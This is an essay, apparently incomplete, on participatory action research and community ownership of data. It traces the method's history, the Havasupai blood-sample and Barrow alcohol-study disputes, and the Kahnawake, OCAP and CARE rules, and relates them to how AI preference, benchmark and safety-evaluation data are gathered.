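# Participatory action research and the ownership of AI evaluation data about communities

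## What participatory action research asks, and how AI test data is gathered

Participatory action research (PAR) is research in which the people affected share in framing the question, gathering and interpreting the data, and acting on the result. Adult educators and sociologists in Tanzania, India, Colombia and elsewhere developed its present form in the 1970s, and development agencies and universities later adopted it. Its founders presented it as an alternative to extractive data collection, in which an outside institution chooses the question, takes the data away, and keeps control and most of the benefit.

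The same dispute now arises in artificial intelligence. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, and they test their systems on questions about illness, disability, dialect or religion. The people these questions concern seldom write them or keep the files. Whether PAR can help depends on what it requires, which is much more than the word "participatory" suggests.

Cornish, Breton and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory action research*, define PAR by the participation and leadership of the people who live with the problem, and by the value it places on what they know from experience. According to Participatory Methods' guide for practitioners, *Participatory Action Research*, participants agree the focus, shape the question, choose how to collect the data, take a central part in the analysis and decide what to do about the result, while the professional researcher becomes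 a facilitator. Wakeford and Sanchez Rodriguez (2018), in *Participatory action research*, offer six features of the method, though they concede that some activists want no fixed list. One of the six is asking who has relevant knowledge and who should have the power.

### From Lewin to Cartagena

The phrase "action research" is older than PAR. Kurt Lewin, a German-born psychologist working in the United States, used it in 1946 for a repeating cycle of planning, acting and finding out what the action had done. Lewin wanted a social science that changed things, including relations between majorities and minorities. The Colombian sociologist Orlando Fals Borda rejected Lewin's work as a forerunner of PAR. In *Knowledge and People's Power*, Fals-Borda (1985) explained that the longer name was meant to distinguish PAR from action research that defends the status quo, and gave Lewin's as the example.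 That is harsh on Lewin, but the disagreement is over who controls the research, and Lewin's cycle can run perfectly well with a factory manager or a government department in charge.

The Brazilian educator Paulo Freire supplied much of the politics of participatory action research. Only people who could read and write could vote in Freire's Brazil, so teaching literacy had political consequences. As Wakeford and Sanchez Rodriguez recount, Freire set up weekly circles in which people learned their letters and talked about justice and power, with teachers who expected to learn from their students. Freire took these ideas to Tanzania in September 1971. According to Hall's *In from the cold* (2005), Freire told an audience there that neutral methodology was as impossible to imagine as neutral education.

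Budd Hall, who organised that visit, had just learned something similar from a failure. Hall's first job at the University of Dar es Salaam was to find out what adults in six districts wanted to study. In *Participatory research*, a published conversation (Hall and Tandon, 2017), Hall calls the procedure of the time a colonial model. A researcher in the capital wrote the questions, as many as five or six hundred interviewers took the questionnaire into the field, and the answers came back for statistical analysis. The design was sound by the standards of the day, and district educators planned courses from the results, but hardly anyone attended. Hall then spent a couple of hours in a bar with villagers, one of whom wanted to know how to keep rain and rodents out of stored grain, and came away thinking that the conversation had taught more than the survey.

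Rajesh Tandon came to the same view in India. During doctoral fieldwork in southern Rajasthan, he met farmers without schooling who knew a great deal about water, soil and animals but began every discussion by saying they knew nothing. By 1978 he was running the New Delhi branch of an international network for participatory research, and in 1982 he founded the Society for Participatory Research in Asia. In *Participatory research in the empowerment of people*, Tandon (1981) argued above all that the people in the situation must control the inquiry, even if an outsider began it. He expected this to be difficult, because experts tend to take charge and ordinary people tend to let them.

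These strands came together in April 1977 at a world conference that Fals Borda organised in Cartagena, Colombia. He still preferred the term "action research" then, and Hall credits him with the first use of "participatory action research" some time later. In September 1977 a smaller group met at a scout camp in Ontario and wrote a seven-point definition, under which the community defines, analyses and solves the problem, and its members are the beneficiaries. Few of the founders' own projects met this standard.

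### Giving the findings back

Fals Borda's distinctive contribution concerns what researchers do with data after collecting it. In the early 1970s, he and a small group of colleagues attached themselves to the National Association of Peasant Users (ANUC), a Colombian peasant movement that was occupying large estates. They researched the history of earlier land struggles so that the movement could reuse whatever had worked. Participatory Methods' *The participatory research of Orlando Fals Borda* describes the two ideas that organised the work. "Critical recovery" meant searching for past institutions and tactics that might be useful again. "Systematic devolution" meant returning the results to leaders and ordinary members in forms suited to their level of schooling.

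The reason for returning results was a complaint about ordinary fieldwork. In *Investigating Reality in Order to Transform It*, Fals Borda wrote that anthropologists who lived among villagers and took notes still kept their distance, and so made those communities victims of "unilateral scientific exploitation". Much of the information had come from the people, so the researchers owed it back to them. They also had to sort and explain it, because raw notes would have been no use to anyone.

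By 1985 the debt had become a property claim. Fals-Borda reported that PAR activists believed knowledge gathered in a community "continues to be the property of the investigated community", even after researchers have sifted and systematised it. In their view, the community has the first right to know the results, to direct them to its own purposes and to authorise publication. Later claims by communities to own data rest on the same idea. The activists' position covers the analysis as well as the testimony, and it gives the community a veto over publication, which most academics would still find hard to accept.

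The study behind this claim covered five peasant communities in Nicaragua, Mexico and Colombia, and it describes in detail how research was returned to them. Fals Borda's teams graded their materials by level. Level zero had no written words, level one combined pictures with short sentences, as in a comic, and levels two and three were monographs and theoretical books made from the same material. For Indigenous people in Cauca who could not read, the teams drew "talking maps" to discuss aloud. In San Agustín Atenango, in Mexico, villagers examined the data in workshops and helped prepare a local history in Mixteco and Spanish, and their tomato co-operative got an accounting manual in Mixteco. Residents of El Cerrito, in Colombia, got a dramatised tape of their community's history to play at home.

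Planners in Managua designed a census, and the residents of El Regadío, a Nicaraguan hamlet, went through the results in open meetings. They corrected errors and filled gaps, but they also disputed the categories. The census listed many women as unemployed, and a resident named Teresa objected: "we are always doing something productive even though no one pays us". A man with one cow complained of sharing a category with cattlemen. Others asked why so few households were listed as fruit growers when everybody had orange trees in the back garden. The meetings led to a plan for a collective vegetable garden for women, because the figures showed that the existing co-operatives contained only men.

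In Colombia, at least, peasants participated less fully in the research than the founding texts imply. The anthropologist Joanne Rappaport studied Fals Borda's personal papers from the ANUC years and found few peasants doing research of their own (*What was Research for the Peasants of Córdoba*, 2021). Peasant leaders had a say in the topics, and villagers helped choose, tell and judge the stories that went into illustrated histories. But the outside researchers seem to have controlled both the collection and the dissemination. They thought peasants lacked the literacy and the time for more, and political work kept crowding out research. The collaboration lasted about three years, until repression and quarrels on the left ended it in late 1974.

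Fals Borda himself had admitted some of this in 1979. He said the most useful and verifiable knowledge from the early fieldwork had come from closed seminars among colleagues, while the peasant and worker groups set up as an alternative to academic opinion had had more practical than theoretical influence. So the evidence is stronger for returning findings to communities than for producing findings with them. A community can receive well-presented results even if it had little part in choosing the research questions.

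### Being consulted and having power to decide

Sherry Arnstein, an American policy adviser who had worked on citizen participation in federal programmes, published "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" in 1969. The ladder has eight rungs, from bottom to top: manipulation, therapy, informing, consultation, placation, partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Arnstein counted the bottom two as no participation and the next three as tokenism. In consultation, officials run surveys and hold hearings but remain free to ignore what they hear. In placation, they put a few chosen residents on a board where others can outvote them. Citizens first gain real power at partnership, where officials must negotiate with them, and their power increases up to citizen control, where they run the programme themselves.

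Arnstein knew that the ladder was a simplification. Neither officials nor residents are a unified group, and a realistic ladder might need 150 rungs. Hall similarly criticizes early PAR writing for using phrases such as "the community" and "the people" that hid differences of sex and race. For example, a committee of village elders may have full control over a project while the women of the village have no say in it.

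For data, the ladder works best when applied to each decision separately: who chose the topic, who wrote the categories, who may read the files, and who can stop publication. The peasants of Córdoba ranked fairly high on the choice of topic and much lower on data collection. A single rating for the whole project would hide that difference, and the same is true of AI projects that describe themselves as participatory.

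A person who presses a thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer is at best on the rung of consultation. A few million clicks can change how a model responds, but people can have this influence without any say over what is asked, why it is asked, or when to stop.

### How developers gather preference and test data

Developers usually make the three kinds of data relevant here much as Hall made the Tanzanian survey. Contracts differ and many are confidential, so what follows describes common practice, with exceptions.

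Preference data record which of several AI answers people judged best. A developer collects prompts, some typed by users of its products and some commissioned, and has a model write two or more answers to each. People then pick the best answer, following a guide by the developer's staff on how to weigh, for instance, accuracy against politeness or helpfulness against caution. Developers usually use the records to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will favour, and then use its predictions to train another model. OpenAI built InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, this way, with contractors it found through the freelance site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI.

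Those contractors are paid by the hour or the task, often through a labelling firm that acts as an intermediary for the developer. They typically sign an agreement that requires secrecy and gives the client any rights in the work. Users who rate answers are unpaid and agree only to the terms of service. In both cases the developer keeps the data and seldom publishes it. Increasingly, a language model known as an LLM judge scores the answers instead of a person. There is then no rater whose consent could be sought, although the judge's standards still come from writing and ratings collected from people.

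A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A university group or a company picks the subject, finds or commissions the items, and decides what counts as a right answer. For MMLU, a 2020 multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, students gathered the questions from exam material already online. Paid specialists write the items for many newer and harder tests. When a team takes items from existing text, the text's authors usually receive no payment and sign no agreement. Most academic teams then post the whole set for anyone to copy. Others keep a held-out test, whose items stay hidden from the developers of the systems being tested, because a published test soon leaks into training data and its scores become unreliable.

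Safety-evaluation data consist of prompts, answers and labels used to test whether an AI system produces harmful output. The developer normally starts from a written policy that lists kinds of harm. Staff or contractors write prompts meant to provoke each kind, and others label the answers against the policy. Payment and paperwork resemble those for preference data, but the case for secrecy is stronger because people could use a good collection of harmful prompts as a guide to misusing AI systems. There are exceptions, such as the transcripts Anthropic released after paying crowdworkers in 2022 to attack its models in conversation.

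Data labelling resembles the survey in Tanzania in that the people who write the questions are far from the people who answer them, and information passes only from those who answer to those who ask. But labellers are workers with a client, and a trade union might do more for them than a research method would. Fals Borda and Tandon wrote for the people whom research is about. In AI evaluation, these are the people whose lives the test items describe and who will encounter the tested system in a clinic, a classroom or a benefits office. A test of whether a chatbot gives sound advice on pregnancy to women in a remote district concerns a community in this sense, as does a list of insults against a religious minority, but an algebra test does not.

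### Consent, ownership, control and possession

Someone who says "our data" may mean any of four things. Consent is a person's permission for a use. Ownership is a legal or moral claim that the data belong to someone. Control is the practical power to decide who uses the data and for what, and to stop a use. Possession is physical or technical custody, such as holding the filing cabinet, the server or the password. OCAP, the First Nations rules for research data, lists the last three separately.

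One manuscript from Fals Borda's circle shows how fully ownership can be separated from possession. Moisés Banquett, a municipal leader of ANUC, shared his life story with Fals Borda a few years after their collaboration ended. The text is now in a documentation centre of Colombia's central bank in Montería, where Rappaport could read and cite it. It remains unpublished because Banquett disappeared and no one is left who could give permission. By the rule of 1985, the story belongs to Banquett or to the peasants of Córdoba, but the bank holds it. The only control over its use is scholarly courtesy, so a less scrupulous holder could publish it.

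With AI data, too, having a moral claim to the data is different from controlling it. A labeller consents by signing a contract, which usually also gives away ownership. A community may have a strong moral claim to test questions about its own illnesses while a company holds the only copy. The law offers limited help, because copyright in most countries protects the wording of a text but not the facts in it, and a community is often not a legal person that can hold rights.

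Because research results can be copied, researchers can share them with a community without giving up control. When Fals Borda's team gave a village its history in pictures, the village gained something and the researchers lost nothing. But he also claimed that communities have the right to direct the results and to refuse publication. That right is harder to grant because it requires someone else to give up some use of the results, which handing over a second copy doesn't achieve.

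One response is to appoint a data steward, a person or body that holds data and decides how it is used on behalf of a community. The steward takes possession and day-to-day control, while the community keeps its claim to ownership. Rempel, Polizzi and Yates adapted participatory action research for data stewardship in Widnes, a town in north-west England, where they followed fifteen residents who worked as community researchers on data about local well-being.

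### Five predictions

Fals Borda, Tandon and Hall stated commitments, such as the moral rule that findings belong to the community. No experiment could refute that rule, but it comes with expectations about what happens when people follow or break it, and those can turn out false. The five predictions below are inferences from the founders' commitments. None of the founders put them in this form, and they might have objected to some.

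1. Measurement: tests whose categories a community sets will match its judgement better than tests set by outsiders.

The census at El Regadío is the model case. Another example comes from India, where Tandon's colleagues redid the official cost-benefit analysis for large dams, using the same method and changing only the data. According to Hall and Tandon, officials had recorded land as barren where residents had dug wells and planted fruit trees, and the dams' estimated benefits shrank once the researchers counted these.

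A test will naturally match the judgement of the people who wrote it, so a fair comparison uses members of the community who wrote neither test. The prediction fails if an outsiders' test matches these members' judgement as well as the community's test does. It also fails if members disagree with one another as much as they disagree with outsiders, because then there is no common judgement to match. Even a match would not show that the judgement is correct. Fals-Borda warned against believing that the people are always right, and every villager may approve of a health answer that is wrong.

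2. Consent: individual consent at collection will not protect the group from secondary use.

Secondary use is the use of data for a purpose other than the one it was given for. The worry is group harm, or damage to members of a group, including those who gave no data, from findings or systems built on other members' data. If the right to authorise publication belongs to the community, as Fals Borda held, no one person can exercise it by signing a form. The founders say little about later reuse, so this prediction goes further beyond their texts than the other four do. Evidence against it would be a case in which ordinary individual consent forms stopped a harmful reuse, or led to redress for people who had never signed one.

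3. Possession: ownership without custody will be hard to enforce.

Most of Fals Borda's papers are in a university archive in Bogotá, and those from his work with ANUC are in the bank's centre in Montería. No one seems to have taken them in bad faith. The peasant organisations were short-lived, so the papers ended up with institutions that lasted longer. AI adds a further difficulty, because deleting a file does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

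The prediction would be wrong if communities without custody of their data regularly got it withdrawn, deleted or relicensed through courts or contracts, at a cost they could bear. If a community held the files and still lost control, that would show that custody is not enough, but it would not refute the prediction.

4. Return: communities that share ownership will get more use from the results.

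The founders of participatory action research describe a case in which researchers searched archives and notaries' offices and established that a diocese had taken land from an Indigenous reservation to build a seminary. The Indigenous movement used the findings to confront the bishop and then took the land back by force. But the movement already had leaders and a grievance, and Fals Borda said that without grassroots organisations the data would not have had the same political effect. Quite possibly, organisation produces the political effect and ownership of the data merely accompanies it.

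A useful test would therefore compare communities that are equally well organised. The prediction fails if communities with free access to the results but no ownership use them as much as owners do. It would also count against the prediction if owners didn't use the results.

5. Cooperation: people who see no return will refuse or withdraw.

Juana Julia Guzmán, a leader of Colombian peasant struggles around 1920, turned away the liberal historians who came for her memories. In 1972, in her eighties, she joined the revived peasant movement and gave its researchers the first credible account of anarchist influence on the country's early unions. Tandon argues more generally that respondents with no influence over research have no interest in it and give poor data, and that payment had failed to fix this. Respondents may want a say in the research. Tandon offers no figures, and he describes careless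 answering, which is much harder to detect than refusal.

The AI industry seems to be a counterexample. Many people keep rating answers for money, with no stake in the outcome. If paid contributors who have no say keep contributing, and their data are as good as the data from contributors who have one, the prediction is false for that kind of work. It might still hold for people whom a company cannot easily replace, such as speakers of a small language or patients with a rare disease.

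## The Havasupai blood samples and the limits of individual consent

The Havasupai are a Native American tribe whose village, Supai, lies at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. Their dispute with Arizona State University (ASU) over blood samples is the obvious test of the second prediction, that individual consent at collection will not protect the group from secondary use. The test is imperfect because much of the individual consent was itself poor.

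The research began in 1989, when a tribe member named Mabel Hanna asked John Martin for help with diabetes, which affected about half the tribe's adults. Martin, an ASU anthropologist who had worked in the village since 1963, brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow. According to the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), Markow also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin told her that the Havasupai would probably not be interested, but she almost immediately applied for a grant to study it anyway, and the application succeeded.

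Martin wrote to the Tribal Council in 1990 describing a project on diabetes, and repeatedly told the council that this was its only purpose. More than a hundred people signed a much broader consent form, whose stated aim Drabiak-Syed (2010) quotes in *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents* as "to study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". Daniel Benyshek, a new collector who worked from 1991 to 1994, noticed that people were wary of signing papers, so he took only spoken consent and told them the research was about diabetes. (Markow maintains that he did collect forms, and that they must have gone missing when she moved to another university.) So some donors had signed a form that arguably covered schizophrenia, while others had agreed only to diabetes research.

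According to the court, more than 200 people gave blood. The diabetes question closed quickly, when Markow reported in November 1991 that there was too little genetic variation among members to conclude that genes explained the disease. But researchers kept using the samples. Drabiak-Syed counts 23 papers and dissertations based on them, 15 of which dealt with schizophrenia, inbreeding or ancient migration. Markow also sent samples to other universities, some with identifying details attached, although the form had said the research would take place at ASU.

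The tribe found out in March 2003, when Martin invited Carletta Tilousi, a Havasupai undergraduate at ASU, to hear a doctoral student present a dissertation on population migration. Tilousi asked whether the student had the tribe's permission. He had assumed that Markow had obtained it. In May the tribe banished ASU's professors and employees from the reservation and announced a press conference. The university then offered an outside investigation. Stephen Hart, the attorney who investigated, delivered a 152-page report that December.

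### The lawsuits and the settlement

Tilousi and 51 other members sued in February 2004, and the tribe sued separately in March. A federal court dismissed the informed consent claim in the only ruling on that subject. It reasoned that the plaintiffs had agreed to have their blood drawn and knew what that involved, so their consent was effective and protected the researchers even if they had obtained it by fraud. Two privacy claims also failed, largely because the plaintiffs had volunteered the blood. Drabiak-Syed objects that the court should have looked to the federal rules for research, which require researchers to explain their purposes. That seems right as ethics, but the court also held that those rules give individuals no right to sue.

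The surviving claims, for negligence and emotional distress, went back to a state court, which dismissed them because the plaintiffs' preliminary letters contained no facts to support the sums demanded, including the tribe's $50 million. The Arizona Court of Appeals reversed the dismissal in November 2008, but it ruled on the requirements for such letters and didn't decide whether the researchers had exceeded the donors' consent.

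The case was settled before a court decided it. *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (Mello and Wolf, 2010) reports that in April 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe. It also had to return the blood in its possession and the documents derived from it, end approval for any research using the samples, and list everyone it had sent them to. The settlement included a five-year programme of co-operation on health, education and economic development. According to Harmon's 2010 news report, the university's governing board acknowledged a desire to "remedy the wrong that was done", which comes close to an apology. The return of the blood was the most important term for the tribe, because 32 of the donors had died by then and their relatives wanted to bury it.

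The Havasupai settlement bound only the parties to it. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *The Future of Genomic Justice for Marginalized Communities* (2024) points out that it set no precedent on informed consent or on who owns genetic material. Another tribe with the same complaint would have to start from the beginning, and the university's lawyers could cite the federal court's ruling against it.

### Those who gave no blood

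Markow's 1991 grant application claimed that the Havasupai as a people had a schizophrenia rate of 7 per cent, against 1 per cent in other populations, and traced every case to the lineages of one man, a shaman who lived in the 1880s. A pharmacist who oversaw medical services at the village clinic knew of no diagnostic study that could have produced that figure. But anyone who believed it would apply it to every member of the tribe, including those who had never met a researcher. The work on inbreeding also concerned the whole tribe, because a claim about how closely the members of a small tribe are related applies to everyone's parents.

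The migration research contradicted the Havasupai account that the tribe came into being in the Grand Canyon. According to The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon*, this origin is the basis of their sovereignty and of their claim to be the canyon's guardians. Members who gave no blood have as much at stake in that account as those who did.

It is harder to say how much harm this did. Long before anyone drew blood in Supai, scientists believed that the ancestors of Native Americans had come from Asia, so one more dissertation probably changed few outsiders' minds. Markow called the plaintiffs' claims "hysterical" and said she was "doing good science", and on migration the science may well have been good. But the grievance was that researchers had used blood given to help with an illness as evidence against the donors' religion, which applies even if the migration findings were true.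 The damage may also have spread to medical care. The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote in 2003 that many of their clients now feared going to the clinic or giving blood for a diagnosis.

### The Barrow Alcohol Study

The researchers in the Havasupai case told many donors one thing and did another, so the case does not show what happens when individual consent is done well. A defender of individual consent could reply that better forms, honestly explained, would have prevented the whole dispute. An earlier study in Barrow, an Inupiat town in northern Alaska, is not open to this objection because nobody misused a sample or sent anything to another laboratory.

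*Misalliances in the Barrow Alcohol Study* (Foulks, 1989) is an account of the project by a member of the research team. The local government wanted to know the causes of the deaths and detentions associated with drinking. In the summer of 1979 the team interviewed 88 Inupiat, from a sample meant to represent a tenth of everyone over 15. Each took a standard screening test for alcoholism and drew a picture of a person, which the team used as a sign of ethnic identity. According to the results, 41 per cent considered themselves excessive drinkers and 67 per cent often had blackouts.

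In January 1980 the research centre and the consulting firm that had hired it gave the findings to the press, shortly before a public meeting in the town. The *New York Times* ran the headline "Alcohol Plagues Eskimos". A wire service added the line "What We Have Here is a Society of Alcoholics". The local government's information officer said the release had done the community irreparable harm, and the director of public safety lost his job. Most of the people the headlines described had not answered any of the study's questions. *Sobriety and alcohol use among rural Alaska Native elders* (2016) links the study to stereotyping of Alaska Natives well beyond Barrow and to their distrust of research.

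Poor measurement was partly to blame. The local government asked a professor at the University of Alaska for a critique, and the professor called the team's method of estimating drunkenness from detentions "ludicrous, both logically and statistically". But a sounder survey could have produced the same headline, which would have shamed the town just as much.

A steering committee of Inupiat leaders had seen the results the November before the researchers went to the press, with slides and a translation, and had endorsed the idea of a town meeting. Later accounts often say that the community had been told nothing by then, which isn't quite right. Barrow's public health director had also asked for numbers that would startle people. Foulks concludes that the team mistook its committees' views for public opinion, and in particular knew too little about the town's younger leaders. Beauvais (1989)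 found the press release puzzling and suspected an attempt to embarrass the people of Barrow into changing. The suspicion was fair, because the consulting firm hoped publicity would shock them into action.

The committees were at the consultation level of Arnstein's ladder. They could hear and discuss the findings, but the firm and the researchers released them. A second signature from each of the 88 interviewees would not have changed that arrangement.

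### What one person can agree to

When I sign a consent form, I accept a risk for myself. If the risk also falls on my cousins, I have no authority to accept it for them, however clear the form or the researcher's explanation. This is the core of the argument for the second prediction.

US regulators have treated research on samples without identifying details as falling outside the rules for human subjects. But as *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* explains, a collection without individuals' names can still stigmatise a group if it keeps the group's name. A paper on schizophrenia among the Havasupai can leave out the names of individuals, but it would make little sense without the name of the tribe.

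The main objection is that stricter consent would stop useful research. Under broad consent, a donor agrees to future studies not yet designed, within wide limits. Its defenders point out that scientists cannot list in advance every question a sample might answer. Tracing donors years later is expensive, and some will have died. In an earlier American case about donated tissue, which Drabiak-Syed discusses, a court feared that a continuing duty to inform donors would discourage medical research and give donors "dead-hand" control over it. Requiring the group's consent could also harm some of its members. A Havasupai family whose son had schizophrenia might have wanted Markow's study to go ahead, and a council veto would have overruled them.

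These are good reasons to let individuals give broad consent, but they do not show that such consent covers anyone else. Asking again would also have posed little practical difficulty in this case, because the tribe had a council, Martin knew its members, and he had already asked it once about diabetes. The objection is much stronger for a national collection of samples from hundreds of thousands of strangers, who have no council and may have nothing in common except a hospital.

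Defenders of broad consent usually rely on an ethics board to review each later study, but the Havasupai case casts doubt on that safeguard. By the time ASU's board approved its first project involving the tribe, Markow's proposal on schizophrenia, she had already been directing blood collection for a summer. Pediatric Ethicscope's *Ethical issues in Genetics Research* suggests that most boards would have rated all the Havasupai research as minimal risk. Drawing blood is safe, so a board that looks for physical danger to the donor will find little.

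The second prediction therefore holds here, with a qualification. Individual consent neither stopped the reuse nor helped the donors in court. But the settlement brought some redress to people who had given no blood, through the return of the samples and the programme of co-operation. The tribe obtained this redress because its government could investigate, banish a university and sue for six years, while the consent forms contributed very little.

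### How researchers responded

Nanibaa' Garrison (2013) interviewed ethics-board chairs and human genetics researchers at American research institutions about what the case had changed. They said it had drawn their attention to Indigenous concerns about genetic studies. But they saw no direct effect on their own work, except for a need to protect themselves by obtaining broad consent or avoiding research with Indigenous communities.

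Both reactions reduce the risk to the institution. Broad consent would make the next lawsuit harder to win but leave the group as exposed as before. Avoidance protects a tribe from unwanted findings, but it excludes a people with one of the world's highest rates of diabetes from research that might help them. Interviews like these can't show how many researchers reacted in either way, and people may not notice gradual changes in their own habits. Even so, Garrison found little sign that the researchers had started asking communities for permission.

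Some communities have made that decision themselves. The Navajo Nation's moratorium on genetic research was still in force in 2024, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine. It began in 2002, before Tilousi asked her question, so the Havasupai dispute cannot have caused it. But it fits the fifth prediction, that people who see no return will refuse. It is also a refusal by a whole nation, which individual consent forms could not have expressed.

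### Scores and trained models

A benchmark score can harm a whole community's reputation, as the Barrow report did. Suppose a developer collects health questions from women in one district, with each woman's permission, and publishes how often a chatbot fails to correct the false beliefs in them. The score measures the chatbot, but readers will also learn, or think they learn, how ignorant the women of that district are, and a newspaper may print only that part. Women who contributed no questions will share the reputation. Removing the contributors' names would not help, because the test has to name the district to be informative.

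The remedy the Havasupai valued most, the return of their samples, is much harder to reproduce with AI training data. A tube of blood is in one place, and its holder can give it back. Training on a piece of text slightly alters a very large number of a model's internal values, which also reflect everything else in the training data, so a developer cannot simply find and remove the text's contribution. Retraining the model from scratch without the text works, but it is very expensive for a large model. Cheaper techniques, known as machine unlearning, are meant to remove the text's effect after training, but it is difficult to check that they have succeeded. If the developer has already let others download the model, it cannot recall their copies.

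The settlement returned the Havasupai blood samples but left the 15 papers in print. A trained model is more like the papers, so a right to withdraw later is worth much less to a community whose data might be used in one than a right to refuse before training starts. The same is true for people who rate chatbots' answers.

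## First Nations rules for owning and holding research data

To refuse a use of its data in advance, a community needs rules that researchers accept before they collect anything. First Nations, the Indigenous peoples of Canada who are neither Inuit nor Métis, have been writing such rules since the 1990s. An early and influential set came from Kahnawake, a Mohawk community about 15 kilometres from Montreal. According to McComber and Macaulay (2016), Kahnawake had 7,645 residents and ran its own health, education and social services, so researchers had to work with people who were used to being in charge.

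The Kahnawake Schools Diabetes Prevention Project began in 1994 as a three-year effort to prevent type 2 diabetes through healthier eating and more exercise. During the first year, the researchers wrote a code of research ethics with a Community Advisory Board that represented the community. An updated version (Kahnawake Schools Diabetes Prevention Project, 2007) also covers research in the community more generally.

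Under the code, the data belong to the community even while university researchers hold and analyse them. Anyone who wants to use the data for a new question needs the board's approval, and the board reviews papers before they go to a journal. But no partner can veto a paper. If the community and the researchers disagree about what a result means, the partner who objects may publish its own interpretation alongside the other. If that isn't possible, the partners hold the paper back, provided that the objector doesn't cause undue delay. Researchers can also use this clause to dissent from the community's interpretation.

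On Arnstein's ladder this is partnership, and for reuse of the data it is closer to citizen control. It also fills the gap that individual consent left in the Havasupai case, because a body that represents the group has to agree to secondary use. Other communities adopted the idea. First Nations Centre's *Considerations and Templates for Ethical Research Practices* (2007), a guide for communities writing their own research codes, explains that these codes often require the community's consent in addition to each participant's. It includes a separate model agreement for sharing data that a community already holds, because a code written for new studies may not cover outsiders who ask to reuse data from earlier ones.

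### Ownership, control, access and possession

OCA, short for ownership, control and access, came out of a 1998 brainstorming session held by the committee in charge of a national First Nations health survey, later named the First Nations Regional Longitudinal Health Survey. *Ownership, Control, Access, and Possession (OCAP) or Self-Determination Applied to Research* (Schnarch, 2004) credits committee member Cathryn George with the idea. The name referred to the Oka Crisis of 1990, an armed standoff over a plan to extend a golf course onto land that Mohawks claimed. The committee added possession soon afterwards, making the acronym OCAP.

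Schnarch defines the four terms as follows:

- Ownership: a community owns information about itself collectively, in the way that a person owns their personal information.
- Control: First Nations are within their rights in seeking to control every stage of research that affects them, including the review of proposals and the concepts behind the questions.
- Access: First Nations must be able to get data about themselves wherever anyone keeps it, and may decide who else gets it.
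- Possession: the community, or a data steward accountable to it, has the data in its hands.

The definition of control is cautious because it covers only a right to seek control, which a university can acknowledge without giving any up. Possession is different because a party either holds the data or does not. Schnarch treats possession as a means of asserting and protecting ownership.

Even a study that takes OCAP seriously can give communities some of the four rights in full and others only in part. In *National Survey of Indigenous primary healthcare capacity and delivery models in Canada*, communities had some control through a say in the questions and representatives on the research team. Each community owned its results and had full access to them, but could not see any other community's. Possession was joint, since both the communities and the research team kept the data, the latter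 in a password-protected database. If a community had fallen out with the team, it could have objected as the owner, but the team would still have had the data.

The committee added possession because of a legal review by Krista Yao. Yao pointed out that people could obtain statistical information held by the government through access-to-information requests, regardless of who owned it or what any written agreement promised. A federal department could therefore sign an agreement in good faith recognising First Nations' ownership of a survey and still have to give the statistics to a journalist who requested them. This supports the third prediction, that ownership without custody is hard to enforce, although Yao was warning of a risk, not documenting disputes that had been lost.

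OCAP has since become part of local rules. For example, Six Nations of the Grand River's *SNGR Research Ethics Handbook* (2025) uses OCAP's definitions in a policy for approving and monitoring research on the territory. Schnarch also expected OCAP to raise participation rates and make answers more accurate, in line with the fifth prediction, but he offers no figures.

### Who holds the survey

Few communities can run a secure database alone, so First Nations set up an institution to do it. In 2009 the chiefs gave a mandate to the First Nations Information Governance Centre, according to *Implementation of the First Nations Data Governance Strategy* (2025) by the Assembly of First Nations, the chiefs' national organisation. The Centre looks after the national survey data and promotes OCAP.

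Under the protocol that Schnarch reported in 2004, nobody could publish a community's or region's statistics without the explicit permission of its authorities, and a committee appointed by the chiefs decided whether national totals could be released. Outside researchers now apply to the First Nations Information Governance Centre's First Nations Data Centre. They can look through the available data and make a request there, as the menu of the Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* shows.

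Researchers may request tables or the individual records behind them. Schnarch advises caution about sharing records, because a table covers one question, whereas researchers can use a file with a line for every respondent to study thousands, including some the community would never have agreed to. He also sees an opportunity for the organisation that keeps the records, because researchers would pay it to run analyses for them and its staff would gain skills and income.

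Even a friendly organisation gains some power over data by holding it. The Government of Canada's *Research Involving the First Nations, Inuit, and Métis Peoples of Canada* (2022), a chapter of the ethics policy that binds publicly funded researchers, describes how the survey divides responsibility for its data. A regional First Nations organisation holds the data, and local authorities decide who may see it. But the organisation evaluates each request first, and its recommendations have considerable influence. A council busy with a housing shortage will often take a statistician's advice about a data request. Unlike a university, the organisation is at least answerable to First Nations.

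First Nations plan a network of regional centres to provide data services to every community, so that they no longer depend on the federal government for their data. But the network also needs federal money to grow. The 2021 federal budget paid for the first phase. That funding expired on 31 March 2025, and in November the Assembly's executive committee approved a call for more.

### Open data and the CARE principles

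Schnarch rejects the view, held by many researchers, that nobody should own data and everyone should be free to learn from it. He argues that somebody with a budget chooses the questions and categories that shape the data, and that the people who object most strongly to data ownership tend to hold a lot of data. The first point is right, as the census at El Regadío illustrates, but it is an argument for having a say in how data are made. Someone could accept it and still think that data should be open to all once they exist.

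The CARE principles are a more direct reply. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published them in 2019 to complement the 2016 FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR is meant to make data easier for both people and machines to reuse. It does not strictly require openness, since a file can be accessible on stated conditions. It also does not address who benefits from the reuse or how the holder obtained the data.

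CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Collective benefit means that Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data. Authority to control recognises their right to govern it. Responsibility requires those who work with the data to show how their work supports the people concerned, for instance by building local skills. Ethics covers harm and justice over the whole life of the data, including unforeseen uses. Open-data advocates want other people to be able to find and use data, and CARE adds the question of whether those people should use it.

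CARE has no equivalent of OCAP's possession principle, so it can apply to data in a university archive or on a public website, where OCAP would require moving the data. But it relies on the holder's willingness to comply. If the third prediction is correct, institutions will endorse CARE more readily than OCAP but will also find it easier to ignore. Some Māori organisations have tried to make similar principles enforceable by writing them into a licence.

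### Applying the rules to AI

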